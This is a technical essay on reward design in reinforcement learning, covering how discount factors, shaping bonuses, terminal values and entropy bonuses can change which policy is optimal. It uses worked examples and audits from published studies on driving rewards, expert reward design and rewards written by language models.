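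Turner and colleagues also worked out which environments allow the best choice to depend on γ. Suppose the agent can move directly from its start to state A or state B, and can move directly to some state C from B but not from A. Some reward function then makes the best choice depend on γ if either the agent can't move directly from the start to C, or it can't move directly from A to B or back to A. If no states A, B and C meet these conditions, the best choice never depends on γ, whatever the rewards.

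Informally, γ matters when the agent can choose between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. The two-route example meets the condition, with the first cell of the direct route as A and the first two cells of the detour as B and C. The condition fails if the agent can jump from any state to any other, because waiting never makes a new state reachable.

### Policies that stay optimal as γ approaches 1

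There are finitely many break-even points, so one of them is the last before 1. A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is optimal for every γ from some value up to but not including 1. Such a policy exists whenever there are finitely many states and actions and the rewards are fixed.

Grand-Clément and Petrik give the proof. In a finite process, the value of a fixed policy is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The difference between two policies' values is also such a ratio, so it is either zero everywhere or zero at finitely many points. There are finitely many pairs of deterministic policies and finitely many starting states, so there is a largest such point. Above it, the ranking of any two policies stays the same, and an optimal policy remains optimal as γ approaches 1.

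A strategy can have the highest undiscounted total without being Blackwell optimal. Without shaping, the two routes tie at γ = 1, but only the direct route is Blackwell optimal, because it has the higher discounted return at every γ just below 1. For strategies that never end, the criterion ranks by average reward first, then breaks ties by earlier differences in reward.

To be close enough to 1, γ must exceed the Blackwell discount factor, which Grand-Clément and Petrik define as the point above which every optimal policy is also Blackwell optimal. In their three-action example it is 0.75. Taking the immediate reward is optimal from 0.5 upwards, but at exactly 0.75 the smaller-loss action is also optimal, so an algorithm that solved the task at that value could return either. They point out that earlier papers often confused the Blackwell discount factor with the value from which one Blackwell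 optimal policy stays optimal.

In the two-route example with a bonus B on step 4, the threshold is the fourth root of 1 − B. It is 0.9 for a bonus of 0.344, 0.9975 for 0.01 and 0.99975 for 0.001. The roundabout route is Blackwell optimal in all three cases, but with the smallest bonus, an agent trained at γ = 0.999 would still do best by taking the direct route. So no single γ below 1 is high enough for every reward function.

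If the rewards are whole numbers of limited size, and the transition probabilities are fractions with a common denominator, there is a limit. Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, give the tightest known bounds. Let n be the number of states, W the largest reward in absolute value and M the common denominator. They construct a task for which the threshold γ satisfies

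(1 − γ)/γ ≤ 1/((2W − 1)Mⁿ⁻¹)

With ten states, rewards no larger than 1 and probabilities in tenths, the threshold for γ is within a billionth of 1, which is too close to 1 for any practical algorithm to train with.

Their guarantee in the other direction is valid but very conservative. For the two-route example with the 0.344 bonus, rescaling the rewards to the whole numbers 43 and 125 gives a guaranteed γ of about 0.999999, although the actual threshold is 0.9. A designer who can list the routes can get a much tighter threshold by finding the roots directly.

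Another of their results makes such a search faster. The threshold is always a point where two policies that differ in just one state have equal value. With ten states and two actions in each, there are 1,024 deterministic policies and 523,776 pairs of them, but only 5,120 of those pairs differ in just one state.

### The task's discount factor and the algorithm's

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) treats reward and γ as together determining how runs are ranked. An algorithm whose γ differs from the task's therefore optimizes a different objective, which Knox describes as a tradeoff for more stable learning.

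*The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) documents the mismatch in work on Atari games, a standard set of tests. Agents usually train on discounted reward, while papers report the average undiscounted reward per episode. This average makes algorithms with different discount factors comparable, but most of the agents were not optimizing it. The paper calls the training and evaluation discount factors γ_train and γ_eval.

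For two given strategies, a mismatch between the algorithm's γ and the task's is harmless if no break-even discount factor lies between them, endpoints included, because the difference in return then has the same sign at both values. With the 0.344 bonus and a task judged at γ = 1, training at 0.95 favors the route with the higher undiscounted total, and training at 0.85 favors the other.

A related method chooses the algorithm's γ by experiment. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains language models to give shorter answers by discounting over tokens. It uses bisection to search for the lowest γ that keeps training accuracy as high as it is without discounting. Above this threshold, discounting only breaks ties among the most accurate policies, in favor of those that give the shortest answers.

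If the risky shortcut succeeds 95% of the time and the safe route always succeeds, they tie when γ⁴ = 0.95, or γ ≈ 0.987. Above this threshold, the agent does best to take the safe route, and discounting only favors the faster of two equally safe routes. Below it, the agent does better to take the shortcut, accepting a 5% chance of failure to finish sooner.

Even when an algorithm's γ is known, the algorithm may not apply it everywhere. Policy-gradient methods adjust a policy directly to raise its return. The exact gradient formula for discounted return gives less weight to states visited later, but common implementations weight all visited states equally. *Analysis of On-policy Policy Gradient Methods under the Distribution Mismatch* (2025) proves that, for policies stored as tables, training converges to the best value despite this bias. For more general policies, it gives an error bound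 that shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1.

### Why raising γ may not close the gap

The obvious cure for a mismatch is to train with a γ closer to 1. Yin and colleagues argue that this can fail when an agent can revisit states. They bound how much total return an agent may lose by learning from discounted return instead. Two of the three terms in their bound shrink as the agent's value estimates improve. The remaining one is

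2L√ξ(1 − γ)M

where L is the greatest possible length of a run, M bounds the value estimates, and ξ is at least 1 and grows when the training data cover the task poorly. More training does not reduce this term. At γ = 0.99, with M and ξ both equal to 1, it is 0.16 for runs of at most 8 steps and 20 for runs of up to 1,000. If the agent can go in circles forever, L is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

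An infinite bound does not prove that anything goes wrong, so the paper adds an example with two ordinary states and an exit. Moving from the first state to the second gives a reward of −1, and so does leaving from the second. Moving back from the second state to the first gives a reward of γ. Starting from the first state, an agent that leaves as soon as it can has a discounted return of −1 − γ, while one that circles forever has −1. Circling therefore has the higher discounted return for every γ between 0 and 1. But each lap loses 1 − γ in undiscounted reward, so the undiscounted total for circling falls without limit, while the total for leaving is −2.

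The mechanism is that raising γ makes the loss per lap smaller and makes more laps count, and the two effects offset each other. That depends on a detail of the example, however. The reward for moving back is γ itself, so every discount factor comes with a slightly different reward function. If the reward is a fixed number c below 1, the two strategies tie at

c = γ² + γ − 1

For c = 0.9, circling is better below γ = 0.966 and leaving is better above it. For c = 0.99, the tie is at γ = 0.997. With fixed rewards, raising γ eventually makes leaving better, as Blackwell's theorem guarantees, but the required γ may be too high to train with.

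Their plots of recorded runs in ordinary control tasks show that runs with the same discounted return at γ = 0.97 often had very different undiscounted totals. An agent that learned from discounted return therefore had little reason to prefer the run with the higher total.

### Changing the rewards to match the totals

Their first remedy keeps γ unchanged and assigns a value to the terminal state. In the example with the exit, a terminal value of 2/γ raises the return for leaving at once from −1 − γ to −1 + γ, which is higher than the return for circling. This remedy deliberately uses the effect that a nonzero potential at the goal produced by accident in potential-based shaping.

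In the two-route example, a terminal value V adds γ⁴V to the direct route and γ⁸V to the roundabout one. With the 0.344 bonus and γ = 0.9, setting V to −0.1 breaks the tie and puts the roundabout route ahead by 0.023, which matches the ranking by undiscounted total. Setting V to +0.1 puts the direct route ahead by the same amount. The designer therefore has to know which route should rank higher before choosing the sign of V.

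When every reward is positive, Yin and colleagues prove that a sufficiently negative terminal value makes the policy with the highest discounted return also have the highest total reward. The value may have to be very large in magnitude. For their ten-state test task, with rewards of up to 20 and γ = 0.99, it is below −2,178. When every reward is negative, they can guarantee only that the agent's policy won't be the worst possible.

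A badly chosen terminal value can teach an agent to end the episode early. In CartPole, where an agent earns 1 per step for keeping a pole balanced on a cart, the break-even terminal value at γ = 0.99 is 100. A policy-gradient agent trained with a terminal value 0.1% higher learned to drop the pole within ten steps, whereas the same algorithm with a terminal value of zero kept it up for the full 500 steps.

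The other remedy changes the rewards in recorded runs. It ranks the runs by total return and reassigns their discounted returns in the same order, so the run with the highest total return gets the highest discounted return, and so on. Among the better runs, it also makes discounted return rise by at least a minimum amount for each extra unit of total return. It then spreads the required change evenly over each run's rewards.

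Suppose the roundabout route has a bonus of 0.2 on step 4. Its undiscounted total is then 1.2, compared with 1 for the direct route, but at γ = 0.9 its discounted return is only 0.624, compared with 0.729. Calibration swaps these two discounted returns by subtracting about 0.031 from each reward on the direct route and adding about 0.018 to each reward on the roundabout one. An agent trained on the altered rewards would learn the roundabout route. This is correct if the total expresses what the designer wants, but harmful if the bonus was only there to guide learning, so shaping rewards must be removed from the totals before calibrating to them.

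Yin and colleagues tested the method on a simulated lunar lander and two walking robots, with three algorithms that learn from stored runs. They switched it on halfway through training. At γ = 0.97, the method improved results in every task, and on the lander it brought them to about the level of γ = 0.99. In tasks of up to 8,000 steps, the method at γ = 0.99 did better than ordinary training at 0.99 and, in most settings, at 0.999. Each result averages only five runs, and the minimum increase needs tuning. On one walking task, raising this minimum from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered one algorithm's average score from 3,470 to 3,041, although scores varied widely between runs.

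### Whether to discount tasks that end

Knox advises leaving every episodic task undiscounted, partly because the return is then easier to interpret. If winning gives a reward of 1 and everything else gives 0, the undiscounted expected return is the probability of winning, which a designer can check against intuition. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) shows how discounting makes the return differ from this probability. If all runs have the same fixed length and the reward comes at the end, discounting multiplies every probability by the same factor and changes no ranking. If a run ends as soon as the agent succeeds, discounting favors early success. At γ = 0.9, a four-step shortcut that works 70% of the time is worth 0.510, while an eight-step route that always works is worth 0.478. Setting γ to 1 makes the return equal the probability again,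 and the return stays finite because the runs end.

Knox also objects that people do not discount exponentially. Pitis (2019) notes in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* that nobody had shown that a fixed discount factor models human preferences in general.

The main argument for discounting is that it makes learning more stable. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* reports that this generally holds for deep-learning agents even when the objective has no discounting. In *Challenges to Solving Combinatorially Hard Long-Horizon Deep RL Tasks* (2022), agents trained with discounting achieved higher undiscounted return than agents trained without it on three reasoning tasks of up to 2,000 steps, where undiscounted return was the stated goal. But at γ = 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away keeps only 0.00004 of its value, so discounting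 can also hide the outcome that matters.

These arguments concern different discount factors, so a designer can accept both. The designer can define the task with γ = 1, adding a penalty per step if speed matters, and train the algorithm at whatever lower γ works. The sweep then has to cover the interval between the two values, and the designer has to repeat it whenever the rewards, the route lengths or the algorithm's γ change.

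Discounting belongs in the task when γ represents a real risk of stopping that the rewards leave out. If a machine has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking down after each step, the gap of 0.004 at γ = 0.999 is a real difference in the chance of success, and the designer can decide whether it is large enough to matter.

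## Checking a whole reward function against the intended ranking

Most reward functions have several added terms, and an agent can usually do far more than choose between two routes, but the same arithmetic still works. Without training an agent, the designer can write down a few runs whose order nobody would dispute, compute the return of each, and check whether the returns put them in that order. If they don't, the designer removes one term at a time to find out which is responsible.

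Suppose the two-route task has two additions: a one-off bonus of 0.2 on step 4 of the roundabout route, and a reward of 0.05 on every step before arrival. Both are well below their own break-even sizes of 0.344 and 0.1. Because a return is a sum, the designer can work out each term's contribution separately. At γ = 0.9, the contributions are:

| Term | Direct route | Roundabout route | Difference |
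|---|---|---|---|
| Goal reward | 0.729 | 0.478 | +0.251 |
| Bonus on step 4 | 0 | 0.146 | −0.146 |
| Reward per step | 0.136 | 0.261 | −0.125 |
| Total | 0.865 | 0.885 | −0.020 |

The reward function wrongly ranks the roundabout route above the direct one. The direct route leads by 0.125 without the bonus and by 0.105 without the step reward, so the error comes from combining the two terms. At γ = 1, the roundabout route leads by 0.4, and removing one term only halves that lead.

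### Driving rewards that ranked a crash above staying parked

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) applied this check to published work. They collected 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten closely, often writing to the authors for missing details. They then compared the return for a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with the return for a car that stays parked. Nine of the ten papers gave enough information to estimate both returns, and in seven of those nine the crash had the higher return.

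Here are five of the nine, with undiscounted returns:

| Task | Crash halfway | Staying parked | Successful drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town driving in the CARLA simulator | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| City driving along a planned path | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| Crossing an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through a crowd | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 |

(For the crowd task, the paper prints −515.71 for the crash. Its own formula gives −2,342, which also matches the odds it goes on to calculate.)

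In the CARLA task, the crashing car earns 500 for distance and 3 for speed, and loses 2 for leaving its lane and 0.00002 for collision damage. Removing the distance term leaves the crash at +1, still ahead of staying parked, and removing the speed term leaves it at 498. No single deletion corrects the ranking, because the damage penalty is too small. Its weight would have to be about 25 million times larger to rank the crash below staying parked.

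Knox and colleagues ignored discounting in these sums, although most of the papers used γ = 0.99 for training. Discounting would not have fixed the seven rewards. In each of them, the car gets more reward from driving than from standing still, and it gets that reward before the crash, so discounting shrinks the crash penalty more than the driving reward.

To calculate the figures, the researchers assumed speeds and route lengths where the papers didn't give them, and they chose the ten papers arbitrarily. Most of the margins are so wide that different assumptions would hardly matter. But the study covers driving research only up to about 2020, and doesn't cover the rewards that companies use today.

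### Indifference points

The two rewards that passed this test could still be too tolerant of risk. To check, Knox and colleagues took three runs in a known order, bad, safe and good, and asked what chance of the good run would make a gamble worth exactly as much as the safe run. That chance is the indifference point:

p = (safe return − bad return)/(good return − bad return)

The risky shortcut in the two-route example has an indifference point of 0.656. A designer can compare this number with the risk people would accept.

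For the intersection task, p is 0.835, so driving is worth more than staying put as long as fewer than about one crossing in six ends in a crash. Knox and colleagues converted this to 0.11 km per collision, counting each crashed trip as half a route. The crowd-driving reward, the strictest of the nine, had an indifference point of 0.962, or about 1 km per collision. They estimated that drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the United States go roughly 2,000 times as far between collisions.

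The indifference point also depends on γ. If we discount every step of the intersection task at 0.99, success is worth 0.64, crashing −9.23 and waiting −0.63. The indifference point rises to 0.871, a slightly stricter threshold, mainly because discounting reduces the penalty for waiting until the time limit.

In an example by Knox, success is worth 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A policy that crashes on one trip in ten then has an expected return of 4, which beats staying parked. For staying parked to beat every policy that crashes more than once in a thousand trips, the crash reward would have to be −9,990. Knox also warns about clipping, where the training code limits rewards to a fixed range. With +1 for arriving and −1,000,000 for a collision, driving and staying parked are equally valued when the probability of arriving is 0.999999. Clipping rewards to between −1 and 1 lowers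 that probability to 0.5.

The usual objection to large crash penalties is that an agent crashes constantly early in training, so it may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen and suggest starting from a better policy, or raising the penalty gradually during training until it reaches its true value. With a gradual increase, the final reward has the right indifference point, and the lenient early phase counts as temporary shaping.

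Comparing gambles can also expose ties. Knox and colleagues consider a reward for the fraction of the route completed. One car always stops halfway, while another completes half its trips and never starts the rest. Both have an expected undiscounted return of 0.5, although the researchers would much rather use the second car. Discounting breaks the tie in the wrong direction, because progress in the second half of a trip counts for less. For a ten-step trip at γ = 0.9, stopping halfway has a discounted return of 0.410, and the other policy has an expected discounted return of 0.326.

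Later work turns the audit into a score. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* introduces a metric for how well a reward function's ordering of runs, and of distributions of runs, agrees with a person's. It warns that the metric can mislead if the stated preferences don't reflect what the person wants. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) extends the idea from tuning rewards by hand to learning them. A score helps compare drafts, but a designer should still look at the individual disagreements, since one of them might involve a crash.

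### How experts design rewards

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a study of how such faults arise. Thirty people with reinforcement-learning experience, mostly graduate students, had an hour to train an agent in a small grid world. The agent's task was to spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry. It could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, food and water were in different corners, and on each step it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Participants set four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not, and chose the learning algorithm and its settings, including γ.

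For 53% of the participants, the final reward function had the wrong optimal policy on at least one layout of the map. Most of these rewards worked when food and water were in adjacent corners and failed when they were in opposite corners. As with the two routes, changing the distance was enough to reverse the ranking.

One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry only, −0.35 for being thirsty only and −1 for being both. The best policy under these rewards is to stand at the water and drink forever, even though the ranking of states looks sensible. A rough undiscounted estimate, with food and water nine steps apart, shows why. Eating earns 0.7 more per step than drinking for about ten steps, until thirst returns, for a gain of about 7. The walk back to the water then earns 1.3 less per step than drinking would have, for a loss of about 12.

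According to Booth and colleagues, 83% of the experts compared the states' merits this way, and only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time. This approach was the main cause of the faulty rewards the researchers saw. Writing out the returns of two runs, one that stays at the water and one that goes back and forth, would have exposed the problem.

They also looked for overfitting, meaning a reward that suits one learning algorithm and does badly with others. They counted participants as having overfitted if one of their earlier rewards beat their final one by at least 20,000 fed steps over 5,000 episodes, with at least one of three standard algorithms. This threshold is low, since it averages 4 of the 200 steps in each episode. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was correct on at least the easy maps, 15 had overfitted. Some differences were far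 larger. One participant dropped a reward that scored 138,092 with one of the algorithms for another that scored 1,031.

In a separate experiment, Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 reward functions at three discount factors, and for each discount factor ranked the rewards by how long the agents went without hunger during training. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.07 between γ = 0.99 and 0.8, and 0.04 between 0.99 and 0.5. One reward function scored between about 5,000 and 20,000 at 0.99, and between about 87,000 and 102,000 at 0.8. Because these scores cover all of training, they combine γ's effect on which policy is best with its effect on how fast the agent learns. Either way, a designer who tunes a reward at one γ can't assume that it will work at another.

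### Rewards written by language models

Designers now also ask language models to write reward code. Wang and colleagues tested this on nine grid-world tasks and four simulated robot tasks, in most cases with ten training runs per method. In one task, the agent had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in an 8 × 8 grid. Agents succeeded 2.3% of the time without shaping. With rewards each written by the model in one attempt, they averaged 58.3%, but results ranged from near-useless to near-perfect depending on the reward.

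One reward function that failed gave 0.02 for every forward step. The agent walked in circles, collected a high total reward and completed the task about 5% of the time. The study used γ = 0.99, so if reaching the goal is worth 1, the break-even reward is 0.01 per step. An agent that circles with more forward moves than turns averages more than that, so the break-even formula predicts a problem with this reward.

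Wang and colleagues then let the model revise its rewards after short test runs. An automatic check flagged any reward that produced a high shaped return but few successes, and the model received this warning with a list of common faults. The success rate on the key-and-door task rose to 97.6%, close to the 100% achieved with a hand-written reward.

Much of the improvement seems to come from the list of faults. On another task, revision reached 86.7% with the full feedback, 70.7% with the list but no specific warnings, and 11.5% with only the scores. When the first attempt also had the list and complete documentation, revision brought no statistically significant gain in any of six comparisons across three models and two tasks.

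The automatic check could also do harm. Two of the robot tasks reward running speed and have no definition of success, so the recorded success rate was always zero and the warning appeared every time. The model then deleted useful parts of its rewards in response. Comparing returns with success therefore works only if the success measure is right, just as an audit based on preferred runs depends on the preferences.

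### Paying for a means

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies a fault that a designer can introduce into a reward function with very small numbers. Its example has three states. The agent usually waits a long time in the common state, which gives no reward, because each attempt to leave succeeds only with a small probability ε. When an attempt succeeds, the agent enters an intermediate state, where the reward is −1 per step. From there it can stay or move on to the goal, which gives a large reward M and sends it back to the common state. The best policy always moves on to the goal, and the worst stays in the intermediate state forever.

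Now suppose the designer replaces the cost of 1 with a small payment b, because the intermediate state is a necessary step towards the goal. The agent can collect b on every step by staying. If it moves on, it earns M once but then waits about 1/ε steps before it can earn anything again. In average reward per step, staying is better when

b > εM/(1 + ε)

With M = 20 and ε = 0.01, a reward of 0.2 (1% of the goal reward) is enough to make staying better. Marklund and colleagues illustrate with a reward of M/20, which by the same formula makes staying better only if ε is below 1/19.

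Their analysis uses average reward, which corresponds to γ approaching 1. At a lower γ the long wait matters less, so the break-even payment is larger. Setting the discounted value of staying equal to that of always moving on gives, for M = 20 and ε = 0.01:

| γ | Break-even payment |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.16 |
| 0.99 | 0.394 |
| 0.999 | 0.218 |
| Approaching 1 | 0.198 |

A reward of 0.3 is therefore harmless at γ = 0.99, but at γ = 0.999 it makes the agent stay at the intermediate state permanently.

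Marklund and colleagues prove a more general result for this example. They consider rewards that mix the true reward with each state's value, which is the reward expected after it. However small the share of value in the mix, staying becomes optimal when M is large enough and ε is small enough. With M = 20 and ε = 0.01, a share of just over 6% is enough.

They name two conditions that make a task sensitive to this error:

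- Some states give high reward, but the agent can't visit them often.
- Other states have high value and are easy to visit often, but give a reward well below average.

The theorem covers only the three-state example, and the paper leaves a general version to future work. The extended version (2025) describes a case that fits the pattern, taken from earlier research on rewards learned from human feedback. In Montezuma's Revenge, the learned reward was high at the top of a ladder on the way to the key, and the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

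Learned rewards are prone to this because people judge a situation partly by what it will lead to. Suppose people compare single steps from the same state and choose by reward plus future value, while the learning method assumes they choose by reward alone. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the method then learns the value function, up to a constant.

A potential-based term can use the same value function safely, because whatever the agent receives for arriving in a state is subtracted on the next step, after discounting, whether it stays or leaves. With the potential set to the optimal value function, the shaped reward is on average r + γV*(s′) − V*(s), which is the optimal advantage, the amount by which an action falls short of the best one. The extended version cites 2024 work by Knox and others, which found that using the exact advantage as a reward preserves the optimal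 policies, but that agents did poorly when the learned reward only approximated it. A learned approximation may not have the potential-based form, so its errors may not cancel over a run.

### Whether to shape at all

Knox advises designers to specify how to measure outcomes rather than how to achieve them, which generally means not shaping. Standard textbooks give similar advice. Against this advice, eight of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues examined closely in the driving study used shaping, and none of them described the shaping separately from the task reward or discussed whether it was safe. In one racing game, the cars failed to take the fastest line partly because the reward function favored staying in the middle of the track.

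Shaping is also often unnecessary. In the study by Booth and colleagues, every available algorithm could learn from the plain task reward, yet 97% of participants shaped it. In a follow-up comparison of 107 rewards participants had written, the plain task reward gave the best results with two of the four algorithms. Agents also did best without shaping on two of the grid tasks in Wang and colleagues' study. In one of these tasks, they reached the goal 64.4% of the time without shaping and 38.2% of the time with a reward that the language model wrote in one attempt.

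Shaping is useful because some tasks are almost impossible to learn without it. In the key-and-door task without shaping, increasing training from 3,000 to 4,500 episodes raised the success rate only from 2.3% to 4.7%.

Knox recommends first writing a task reward that passes the audit without any shaping, then adding shaping as a separate function if learning requires it. Plotting the two returns separately shows whether the agent is improving at the task or only collecting more shaping reward. Knox and colleagues consider trial and error acceptable for tuning a shaping function but not for changing the definition of the task, so keeping the two functions separate also makes trial and error less risky. If the shaping isn't potential-based, the designer can repeat the audit with the shaping included or phase the shaping out before training ends.

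### Measuring the distance between two reward functions

A designer may want to know whether two reward functions are equivalent, for example after rewriting the code. Comparing their values directly would exaggerate the difference, because rescaling a reward or adding a potential-based term leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. EPIC, a measure introduced by Gleave and colleagues in 2021, ignores such changes. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) explains how EPIC works and where it fails.

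EPIC first converts each reward function R to a standard form:

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

The capital letters stand for states and actions drawn at random, with S and S′ drawn from the same distribution. If R contains a shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), the first expectation contributes −γΦ(s′) and the second +Φ(s), which cancel the shaping term. The remaining averages of Φ cancel one another. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms, which removes differences in scale. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for exact opposites.

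The standard form also removes any constant that the designer adds to every reward, but in tasks that end, such a constant can change the ranking of strategies. In the two-route example at γ = 0.9, adding 0.2 to every step, including arrival, makes the roundabout route better than the direct one, because 0.2 exceeds the break-even amount of 0.111. EPIC would still give the original and changed reward functions a distance of zero if it compared only the steps up to arrival. To detect the difference, the designer has to include the terminal state, with its reward of zero, in the comparison.

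A second weakness is that EPIC's formula uses random states, so it needs average rewards over steps from any state to any other, and most of these steps can never happen. In a 10 × 10 grid there are 10,000 ordered pairs of states, but an agent that moves one cell at a time can make fewer than 400 different moves. If the designer has only recorded runs to work from, the rewards for the missing steps are unknown, which distorts the averages, and the shaping terms may no longer cancel. According to Nyanhongo and colleagues, a later measure called DARD uses more realistic steps but remains sensitive to missing ones. The STARC family of measures bounds how much return an agent could lose by optimizing one reward instead of the other, but it requires value functions, which can take about as much computation as training an agent.

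Nyanhongo and colleagues propose a variant, SRRD, with extra averages that make it less sensitive to gaps in the data. They tested it in settings from small grids to the strategy game StarCraft II, and it was better than the earlier measures at telling whether two learned rewards came from the same agent. A designer checking a rewritten reward needs a stricter test than this, because a bonus on a single step can reverse the order of two routes while barely changing a correlation over thousands of steps. Even when the distance is very small, the designer still needs to compute the returns of the runs that matter.

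## What a learning agent does when strategies tie or nearly tie

When two strategies tie, a trained agent still takes one of them or mixes the two. The outcome depends on details of training that the designer may never have considered. These details can also outweigh a small difference in value between the strategies.

With a one-off bonus of 0.344 on step 4 of the indirect route, both routes have a discounted return of 0.729 at γ = 0.9.

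### Starting estimates and early luck

Suppose the agent keeps one estimate per route, always takes the route with the higher estimate, and after each run moves that route's estimate halfway towards the return it received. Both estimates start at 0, and the agent happens to try the roundabout route first. That route's estimate rises to 0.365 while the other stays at 0, so the agent never tries the direct route. If both estimates start at 1, the first try lowers the roundabout route's estimate to 0.865. The agent then tries the direct route, and it keeps switching between the two routes as both estimates fall towards 0.729.

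Low starting estimates can also lead an agent to prefer a clearly worse route. Without the bonus, the roundabout route is worth only 0.478, but an agent that tries it first estimates its value at 0.239 and the direct route's at 0. The agent then needs some random exploration to discover that the direct route is better.

The risky shortcut, which yields a return of 0.729 with probability 0.656 and otherwise zero, has the same expected return as the safe eight-step route, 0.478. Suppose the agent tries each route once, then always takes the one with the higher average return so far. If the shortcut fails on its first or second try, which happens 57% of the time, its average drops below 0.478 and the agent abandons it for good. Otherwise the agent keeps taking the shortcut until its average drops below 0.478, which is certain to happen eventually because the shortcut's true value is no higher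 than that. So this agent always ends up on the safe route, even though the two routes tie.

Estimation error can make the choice between nearly tied routes almost random. Suppose each route's estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.05. When the gap between the routes' values is 0.251, the agent chooses the wrong route about once in 5,000 times. A bonus of 0.33 reduces the gap to 0.010, and the agent then chooses wrongly 44% of the time. With no bonus but γ = 0.999, the gap is 0.004 and the agent chooses wrongly 48% of the time.

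In the simplest policy-gradient method, each run makes the route taken more likely, in proportion to its return. With a learning rate of 1 and an even chance at the start, three indirect runs in a row raise that route's probability from 0.5 to 0.82. One direct run would then lower it to 0.58. These updates cancel on average, but as the policy drifts toward one route, the agent takes the other less often and so has fewer chances to correct the drift. Most implementations subtract an average return before each update. If the routes tie exactly and their returns aren't random, the difference is zero and the agent's probabilities don't change.

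### Bonuses for random action

Many algorithms also reward the agent for acting randomly, so that it keeps exploring. The usual bonus is a weight β times the entropy of the agent's action probabilities. Entropy is 0 when the agent is certain to take one action and ln k when it chooses evenly among k actions. If the algorithm adds this bonus to the reward, the best policy takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/β), where Q includes future bonuses.

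This favors routes with more open choices. Suppose the direct route is a narrow corridor and the roundabout route is two lanes wide from step 2 to step 4, so that on each of those steps two moves are equally good. Each such step earns β ln 2, or 0.693β. Discounted to the start, the three steps are worth

(0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729) × 0.693β = 1.69β

With the 0.344 bonus, the task rewards tie, so the odds of taking the roundabout route are exp(1.69β/β) = 5.4 to 1, a probability of 84%. This ignores moves that waste a step, since a small β gives little incentive for them. Because β cancels, even a tiny weight gives these odds when the tie is exact. For strategies that tie at γ = 1, the odds would be 8 to 1, since there are eight ways to walk the wide route and one way to walk the corridor.

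The agent can still favor the wide route when the direct route is worth slightly more. If the waypoint bonus is 0.33, the direct route is worth 0.010 more. But with β = 0.01, the wide route gains 0.017 in entropy bonuses, and the agent takes it 66% of the time.

Policy-gradient code often adds the entropy of the current choice to the training objective instead of to the reward. This pulls each choice towards even odds but gives the first step no credit for randomness later on the route. To predict which strategy the agent will favour in a tie, a designer therefore has to check where the code adds the entropy bonus.

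### Agents trained on rewards with the same ranking

Potential-based shaping can still change how an agent learns. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Nodirjon Khabibullaev and Rajat Dandekar measured this in 160 training runs. They registered their conditions, measures and statistical tests before running each main experiment.

The agent starts in one corner of a 9 × 9 grid and has 324 steps to reach the opposite corner. In one task, a wall with a single opening crosses the grid. In the other, a line of lava replaces the wall, and stepping into it ends the run with no reward. The map changes with every run. The agent receives a reward between 0.1 and 1 for reaching the goal, with more for arriving sooner. It has no memory and sees only a 7 × 7 or 5 × 5 square of cells. It trains with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, for three million steps at γ = 0.99 without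 an entropy bonus.

Only the shaping reward differed between conditions. Two potentials used minus the distance to the goal divided by the starting distance, with distance measured in a straight line for one and along the shortest open path for the other. Both followed the exact formula, with zero potential at the goal and in lava. The one-sided bonus used the straight-line distance. Each table entry gives the success rate on test maps, averaged over the whole of training and over ten runs, with the number of runs that never learned in brackets.

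| Shaping | Wall, 7 × 7 view | Lava, 7 × 7 view | Wall, 5 × 5 view | Lava, 5 × 5 view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.89 (0) | 0.56 (1) | 0.94 (0) | 0.44 (2) |
| Straight-line potential | 0.90 (0) | 0.45 (3) | 0.82 (0) | 0.45 (1) |
| Shortest-path potential | 0.88 (0) | 0.84 (0) | 0.65 (3) | 0.79 (0) |
| Shortest-path potential, raised by 1 | – | – | 0.61 (2) | – |
| Straight-line potential, lower beside lava | – | 0.47 (1) | – | – |
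| One-sided bonus | 0.00 (10) | 0.00 (10) | – | – |

On the lava task, agents learned faster with the shortest-path potential than without shaping. The evidence was borderline with the larger view (p = 0.0499, after correction for multiple comparisons) and clearer with the smaller one (p = 0.007). The straight-line potential had no detectable effect on the lava task, but it slowed learning on the wall task with the smaller view (p = 0.002). A shaping reward that leaves the best policy unchanged can therefore still be worse than no shaping. The researchers expected shaping to help more when the agent sees less, but they found no evidence of this in their planned test.

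Agents without shaping soon learned to avoid the lava but often failed to find the opening. Of their runs that timed out, 88% ended without crossing the line. The shortest-path potential helped with this by rewarding each step towards the opening, even when that step increased the straight-line distance to the goal.

Random choice also helped these unshaped agents. When they always took their most probable action, 38% of test runs timed out, all in loops. When they drew actions from their learned probabilities, 22% timed out and about 2% ended in lava. An agent without memory has the same action probabilities each time it returns to the same view, so it repeats itself if it always takes the most probable action.

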